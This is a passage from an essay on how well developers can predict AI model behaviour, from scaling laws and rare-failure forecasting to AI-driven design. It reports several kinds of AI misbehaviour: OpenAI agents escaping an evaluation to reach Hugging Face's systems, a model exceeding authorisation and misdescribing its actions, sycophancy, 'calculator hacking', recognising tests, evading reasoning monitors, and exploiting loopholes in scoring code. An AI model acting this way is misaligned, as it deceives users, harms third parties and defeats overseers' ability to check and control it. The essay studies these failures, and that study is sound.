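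An insurer's forecast fails if everybody starts driving differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a change at least that large. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far a measurement applies beyond its original conditions. Researchers can study part of that question with existing models, by using results from small models to predict those of large ones, and results from a few queries to predict those of many.

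### Scaling laws

Developers most often forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A loss of 3 means a typical probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 1.88 means about 15 per cent.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the computation, data or parameters used in training. A common form is

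L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, and a and b describe how quickly the rest disappears. Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and end with losses of 3.000, 2.691 and 2.446. The curve L(C) = 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.1) fits all three. For a run of a million units, 10,000 times the largest of them, it gives

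L = 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.251 ≈ 1.88

Such a long extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the developer rounds the three losses to 3.00, 2.69 and 2.45 and fits the curve again, the forecast becomes 1.92. Rounding errors of less than 0.004 in the data shift the forecast by nearly 0.05, so developers need careful measurements from more than three runs.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after training began, researchers predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was very accurate, and few designers in any field have extrapolated so far with so little error. But OpenAI published the prediction only after the result was known, so outsiders have to trust its account of when the prediction was made.

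The same report gives an early example of a forecast that would have failed. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, several models had done worse as they grew larger. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

### From loss to tasks

People who use a model care about what it can do, and a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance on a particular task. In the simplest cases the two are related by

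y = a exp(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the model's loss on a body of text set aside for measuring it, and a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a relationship like this holds. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend at all.

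Sudden jumps can come from the way a task is scored. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 50 per cent of the time, independently, will produce a correct answer about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent per word it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on single words may rise steadily while its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by scoring each word, although Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some jumps remained under other measures.

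The trend also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve faster at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Small differences in how researchers set up a test can change the trend too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell irregularly in one study and improved smoothly in another.

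The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and methods, so it doesn't measure the share of all useful abilities that developers can predict. Some of the irregular trends may be avoidable. In one study, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend because the models were too similar in loss. A trend appeared when another study used models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until better techniques made training routine, and the same could happen with forecasting.

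A later review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to capability, even across models of different sizes and architectures, as long as they are trained on the same data. A developer who changes only a model's size may therefore be able to predict its abilities fairly well. But developers often change the data because they want different abilities.

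### Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

Knowing what a model can do still leaves open how often it will do something its developers don't want. If it misbehaves with probability p on each query, independently, then

chance of no misbehaviour in n tests = (1 − p)^n

A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 99 per cent chance (0.999999^10,000) of never appearing in 10,000 tests, but it should appear about 100 times in 100 million queries. Developers would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even 10,000 tests without a failure are weak reassurance, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million queries.

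Those volumes are realistic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If each of them sent only one message a week, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 500 times a week.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to get more information from a small set of tests. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query once and give a harmful answer to the same query on another attempt. They call the probability that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester can often calculate this probability for one specific answer directly from the model, without waiting for the answer to appear.

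The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises as they try more queries. If p(n) is the probability for the worst query in a set of n, they find that approximately

−log p(n) = k × n^(−s)

where k and s are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). Multiplying the number of queries by ten has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then succeed about 1.7 per cent of the time, although somebody who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

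Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using four of Anthropic's models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must often have been wrong by a factor of thousands, but most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little practical difference. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores did so 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for theirs.

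They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and forecast whether any would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's test answers may not match how it acts.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those the model will receive after release. This is reasonable for ordinary users from one month to the next, but less so for people trying to misuse a model, who read about what worked for others and change their approach. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets of queries at most a thousand times larger than their test sets, whereas a popular product may receive millions of times as many queries as its developers tested.

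### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test queries resemble real ones by using real ones. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. In effect, they were estimating

rate of misbehaviour = the sum, over all conversations, of P(conversation) × P(misbehaviour | conversation, new model)

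with the first factor taken from the old model's users and the second measured on the new model. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at what happened after release, although the forecasts reflected a change they made to the method after the release date. They also analysed three earlier releases in retrospect. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the older tests. The older tests used prompts chosen because they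 had caused trouble before, which made the tests better suited to finding failures than to estimating how common failures would be.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers compared their forecasts with a naive forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Their method was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would give, and was no better on average. It beat the naive forecast mainly where behaviour had changed a lot. Replayed conversations can therefore help a developer learn what a new model will do differently, but the predicted rates, taken at face value, may be no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing will change.

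The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while giving the impression that it searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the software they used for testing and the software users had. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will type. But the researchers identified the differences only when they had real results to compare with.

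Replaying conversations is harder when the model does more than talk. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may search files and send requests to other computers, and testers can't safely let an unreleased model do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model given a real and a simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitator had access to the original code and past tool responses, among other things, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

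Even a perfect replay can miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. A new model may also attract uses that are missing from old conversations because people hadn't yet thought of them.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

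OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Designers of machines have the same problem when parts that work well separately interfere with each other, but here nobody could identify the interfering parts.

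Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's managers gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and released the model.

They should probably have given the A/B test less weight. It measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to get it in a test, whether or not its answers are good for people. So although the test correctly predicted that users would like the model at first, it was a poor guide to whether the model's answers would be good for them.

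The problem was also foreseeable, unlike many surprises. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and in its published specification the company had told the model to avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A written requirement guarantees little about how a trained model will behave. An engineer who specifies a steel plate 20 millimetres thick can measure it on delivery, but OpenAI had no measurement for flattery.

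### Emergent misalignment

Researchers had less warning of emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code as expected, but it also gave hostile and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who studied the effect later that year, report that a survey of experts before publication showed that the result was highly unexpected.

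Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, but it varies a great deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that when the training was repeated on GPT-4o, misaligned behaviour rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 points on a general test of alignment. The researchers then trained open models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice, with different random starting points, and counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared both times. They also cite a study that found no sign of the effect in one model, Qwen3-32B, so a developer who had tested only that model would have concluded that the training was harmless.

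Models that initially behaved better tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may be partly because a well-behaved model has more room to get worse. Still, the result is a reason for developers not to assume that a good starting point will protect a model from bad training data.

Researchers may be able to predict some of the variation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training. They found that this activity could help predict how misaligned the model's answers to those questions would be after the training, though they describe some of these results only as potential signals. Developers who know about the effect can now look for it, but in 2024 a developer would have had little reason to ask a programming model for its opinions about people.

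### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. That assumption failed for cars when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without being programmed to, because its training data include many exam questions and descriptions of AI evaluations.

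Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. It usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while taking it, so the researchers also checked the model's written reasoning for evidence that it had noticed. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of the records from alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of those from real use.

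Tests can be very misleading when a model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and 0.01 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.02 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.95 per cent, nearly 50 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. A test cabin that was unlike the ones in service misled the Comet's makers in a similar way.

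The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company thinks the cause may be what a model believes a test is measuring. A model that thinks it has been given a hacking puzzle, for example, might treat a "keep out" notice as part of the puzzle. Models that did better in these tests still tended to do better in use, so a test can be a fair guide to which of two models misbehaves less even if it gives a poor estimate of how often each misbehaves.

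Replayed conversations reduce the problem because they begin with something a real person wrote. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of signs of test recognition differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between replayed and real conversations. But the problem may be growing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had in September. Testers therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic to keep them equally informative.

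### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, a test caused harm when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation of their hacking ability while trying to complete their assignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they compromised external accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers' prediction about function, that the barriers around the test would hold, was wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its network controls and monitoring.

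Based on the incident, the company also built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will exceed its authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra seriously misbehaved about half as often as Sol.

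However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. All of these attacks were simulated.

All of these results could be accurate. The model may have learned to stay within bounds in situations like the July incident but not everywhere, or it may have recognised one test more easily than another. Either way, the result of zero is much weaker evidence than it looks. When developers build a test from a known failure and the next model passes it, they have shown that they fixed that failure, but they have learned less about failures that nobody has seen yet.

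OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for permission. Yet it was better at finishing difficult work, where earlier models had tended to give up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

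This is a success for testing, because the company found the problem before customers did, but it is less of a success for design by prediction. OpenAI's developers had just made a model that scored zero on their own test of overstepping, and they presumably expected its successor to be at least fit for release. They discovered the problem only after training and testing the new model, and then still had to investigate the cause. If they could calculate the effect of training as engineers calculate the effect of changing a beam's thickness, they could have predicted the problem, or at least explained it at once.

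OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check how it would have behaved with the public. Researchers can learn more from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. In the company's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If OpenAI measures the same behaviour in public use, it can find out whether the tests predicted it.

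### Staged release and monitoring

Since tests will miss some things, developers also try to limit how much harm a model can do before they notice a problem. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and planned to release it to ordinary subscribers over the following days.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, and its developers need two days to fix the problem after it appears. If they release the model to everybody and it receives 100 million queries a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 200 times before they fix it. If they first release it to a group that sends a million queries a day, they can expect the first case after about a day and about two more while they work on the fix. The staged release reduces the number of cases from about 200 to about three, and the developers don't need to predict what the danger will be.

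Releasing a model to a small group first works only if those users resemble the later ones and the harm shows up quickly. A trial with organisations that use the model for accounting won't show how it treats a lonely teenager. OpenAI also gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to a small group first, and they liked it. The company said afterwards that it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A few days with a few users wouldn't have shown whether such people were becoming dependent on the model. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would in some cases let volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly, which might catch complaints that ratings miss.

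Monitoring can catch some problems that appear later. OpenAI runs an automated check for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, and the check uses considerable computation. Jones and colleagues suggest also using monitoring to track the highest elicitation probability among real queries. If that probability rises steadily, developers can estimate how much longer they can run the model before somebody gets a dangerous answer.

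A monitor for rare behaviour produces mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. If 100 out of 100 million replies are dangerous, a monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies will raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 will be real, a far smaller share than with Philadelphia's burglar alarms. Developers can have a second, more careful model check the alarms, but it will wrongly dismiss some of the 90 real ones.

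The monitor also has to work quickly, and somebody has to respond, because an agent can send thousands of requests in a few hours. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

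Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi, the company also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Developers who rely on monitoring because they can't predict a model's behavior well therefore still have to predict whether monitoring will work on the next model.

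Developers can sometimes restrict a model instead of predicting what it will do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Like the switch to a fireproof material, this removes the need for a prediction, because developers don't have to know what an agent would do on the internet if it can't get there. They still have to predict whether the barrier will hold, and the agent in September had found a gap in one.

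## AI systems as designers

Sotala made his claim about design in a paper he wrote in 2016 on how much more capable than people an AI system could become. He published a revised version in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in 2017. If designing depends on prediction, whatever limits prediction also limits how well any system can design.

### Sotala's case for better prediction

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will achieve a goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

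1. Human experts predict by recognising patterns and by simulating in their heads what will happen next.
2. An AI system could run much larger simulations and find patterns that people miss.
3. Prediction has limits, but there is no reason to think that people are close to them.
4. Therefore an AI system could become substantially better than people at achieving goals.

For the second premise, he cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models, by contrast, can handle thousands of variables. For the third, he notes that the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and that the brain already uses a lot of energy. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the brain size these constraints allow.

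Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which human superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If political uncertainty grew exponentially, as errors in weather forecasts do, looking three times as far ahead would require vastly better information. The superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else, so the other participants were probably far from the limit of what could be predicted from it. But Sotala notes that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

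The third premise is plausible for intelligence in general, but people may be close to the limit on a particular task. A wind turbine in open air can capture at most about 59 per cent of the power in the wind that would otherwise pass through its rotor. The best large turbines capture nearly 50 per cent, so even a perfect designer could get only about a fifth more power from a rotor of the same size, though they might make it much cheaper.

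The revised paper is also more cautious than the first version, in which Sotala thought it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks.

### The argument from limits to prediction

Sotala was replying to Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence, two AI researchers who argue that the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. As he summarises their argument, looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities while errors in the forecaster's model accumulate, so beyond some point extra computing power hardly helps. Lawrence concludes that there is probably "a limit on the degree to which an entity can be intelligent."

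Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a more precise version of this argument by imagining a system with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Its measurements would never be perfect, so it could not forecast the weather in detail far ahead, as the forecast-horizon formula implies. Because single neurons can behave chaotically, Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for the same reason, and that this would make people harder for an AI to manipulate. They accept that nobody knows how much chaos affects the brain as a whole.

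Heninger and Johnson also accept that AI could far surpass people at many tasks, so they disagree with Sotala less than their title suggests. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosts a copy of their post, complained that they had conflated two questions, since a system could be far better than people without knowing everything.

Another reader replied that people cope with the weather by building things that work in any weather, as well as by forecasting it. Likewise, a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it instead of calculating its path through the bumpers. One response in *The Power of Intelligence*, another copy of the discussion, is that the limits therefore matter more for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, than for an AI that acts. But even an oracle could recommend plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

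A third reader argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others objected that steering a system requires predicting what the push will do, and that the steering has to continue. People who react quickly can also cancel someone else's push.

The replies are convincing when the designer can choose what the design depends on, but less so when a product's success depends on what millions of people decide to do, because the designer can't avoid relying on them.

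### AlphaEvolve

Some AI systems have now produced designs that people can measure. Google DeepMind announced one of them, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It pairs language models that suggest changes to a computer program with an automatic test of each result, so it carries out Simon's cycle of generating and testing. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program.
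2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other successful versions and their scores.
3. A language model suggests changes. A fast model supplies most of the suggestions, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
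5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions, including some that differ a lot from the current best, and returns to step 2.

One result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving compounds for large matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix needs five rounds, so it takes 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, about 10 per cent fewer. (A computer might not finish any sooner, since additions and moving data also take time.)

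The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which the company says recovers 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve made one operation in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Outsiders can check the mathematical results but not the savings Google reports.

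In January 2026 Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues published *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which describes a system that keeps training a language model on a problem while trying to solve it. They used a freely available model and spent a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of their results show how much the room for improvement varies.

One was a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Someone splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and then, for each possible difference, counts the pairs with one number from each group that differ by that amount. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be, as a multiple of n, when n is large. The best answer people had found was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924, and the 2026 system to 0.380876. But mathematicians had already proved that the answer cannot be below 0.379005, so no system, however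 intelligent, could improve on the human result by more than about half a per cent.

The other was a programming competition for graphics chips, where the system wrote code that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entry. The human programmers were clearly far from the limit. Sotala's third premise was right about this problem but wrong about Erdős's, so whether people are near the limits of prediction depends on the problem.

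These systems also improved on human designs without necessarily being better than people at predicting which changes would work. Suppose one suggestion in 1,000 is an improvement. A programmer who tries ten a week will find one about every two years, but a machine that tries 10,000 a day will find ten a day. If each test took two years, however, most of the machine's advantage would disappear.

### How accurate the evaluator is

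A designer who can generate and test a great many candidates still needs the tests to be accurate. If the candidates' true merits and the evaluator's errors are both normally distributed, then on average the candidate with the highest score is better than a typical candidate by

gain = r × s × m(N)

where r is the correlation between score and true merit, s is the standard deviation of true merit, and m(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain in units of s.

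| Candidates tested | Perfect evaluator (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.46 |

Choosing the best of ten candidates with a perfect test gives a slightly better result, on average, than choosing the best of a million with a test whose scores have a 0.3 correlation with the candidates' actual quality. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applied similar reasoning to drug research and found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 could improve results as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

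The formula may make a long search look better than it is, because errors often don't follow a normal distribution. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the code that scored its answers. If that code allowed too much rounding error, for example, AlphaEvolve might find an answer that scored well only because of the rounding. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, and a more powerful search makes it worse.

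Formal proof has a nearly ideal evaluator. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, and it usually finishes in seconds or minutes. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A program's speed is also easy to measure, but its correctness is harder to test because nobody can try every input. A search through thousands of wind turbine blade designs would depend on a model of the airflow, and the blind tests showed that such models can be badly wrong.

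Sotala expected that AI systems could master mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world, while physics would probably need new experiments. He thought an AI might gain enough capability from fields like the first two alone, but that depends on whether skill in them carries over to other fields. A better programmer can write a faster simulator but can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

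### Thompson's evolved circuit

Designers can avoid a simulator's errors by testing the real object. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, did this with an electronic circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a chip with internal connections that software can rearrange. He wanted a circuit that would give one steady output for a 1-kilohertz signal and a different one for a 10-kilohertz signal. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which an engineer would normally rely on to time the signals.

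Thompson began with 50 random circuits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip and measured how well the circuit told the signals apart, then combined and altered the best ones to make the next 50. After about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, he had a circuit that distinguished the signals almost perfectly. Each test took roughly five seconds, so the whole process took two to three weeks.

Nobody had predicted how the circuit would work, and Thompson could not fully explain it afterwards. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Ordinary circuit simulators leave out such effects, so an engineer could not have used one to find this design or check that it worked.

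The circuit is an example of successful design with very little prediction, but it was fragile. It worked reliably only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly what the chip had experienced during the tests, and did worse on another part of the same chip. Conventional digital circuits avoid most of this trouble by treating every voltage above a certain level as a 1 and every voltage below a lower level as a 0, so small differences between chips don't matter.

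Thompson later tested circuits on several chips at different temperatures, which produced more robust designs. But to decide which conditions to vary, he had to predict where people would use the circuits.

### AI-designed drugs

Drug designers can't test thousands of candidates in people, so they first narrow the choice with calculations and tests on cells and animals. Then they run human trials, which take years. In phase 1, they mostly check whether a drug is safe enough to continue. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works, and in phase 3 they try to confirm those signs in many more patients.

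Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best-known drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug would block and to design the molecule, and says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the drug. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2 trial in which 71 patients in China were randomly assigned to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks.

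The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.

That is encouraging, since this disease usually makes breathing steadily worse. But the difference of about 119 millilitres has a 95 per cent range of roughly −10 to 250, calculated from the ranges reported for the two groups, so it could be due to chance. It was also the best result of the three drug groups, so it probably overstates the benefit. A larger and longer trial would be needed to determine whether the drug works.

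Success rates across many drugs are more informative than one trial. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 (88 per cent) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

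The pattern makes sense if AI is better at predicting a molecule's properties than at predicting its effect on a disease. Chemists have decades of data on which molecules are poisonous or break down too quickly, but they understand many diseases poorly. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, for example, was safe in a 2023 trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation. The companies may also have chosen proteins already known from other drugs to be safe to block, which would raise their phase 1 success rate without any help from AI.

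In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had worked better than a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so people disagree about whether it is an AI-designed drug. The success rate for AI-designed drugs depends partly on which drugs are counted as AI-designed.

Even an AI that designed molecules perfectly would not speed up drug development much while human trials take as long as they do. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes seven. If AI cuts the first stage to 18 months, the total falls from 11 years to eight and a half. An AI that could predict the trial results would save far more time, mainly because drugs that would fail would not be tested.

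### Predicting use and wider effects

AlphaEvolve's evaluators and the tests of Thompson's chip measured how well a design functioned. Finding out how people will use a design takes longer. A website can test a new page on its visitors within days, but the number of visitors limits how many tests it can run. If a site has 10 million visitors a week, each test needs 200,000, and each visitor takes part in only one test, the site can run 50 tests a week, however many pages an AI system designs. These tests also measure clicks or approval, and the GPT-4o update showed that such measures can be a poor guide to whether something is good for people.

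Sotala suggests that an AI could learn to predict people from the enormous record of their behaviour online. It could read the start of a conversation, predict the next message, and compare its prediction with the actual message. It would learn a great deal about how people usually behave, but it couldn't learn from the record what they will do with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

There is some evidence that AI can also help predict how people will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and reported the results in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Predictions that accurate would be very useful to designers, but the participants in these experiments had only read something and answered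 questions about it. Predicting how drivers will adapt to a new kind of brake over three years is a different task. The programmers in METR's study couldn't accurately judge a tool's effect on their own speed even after using it.

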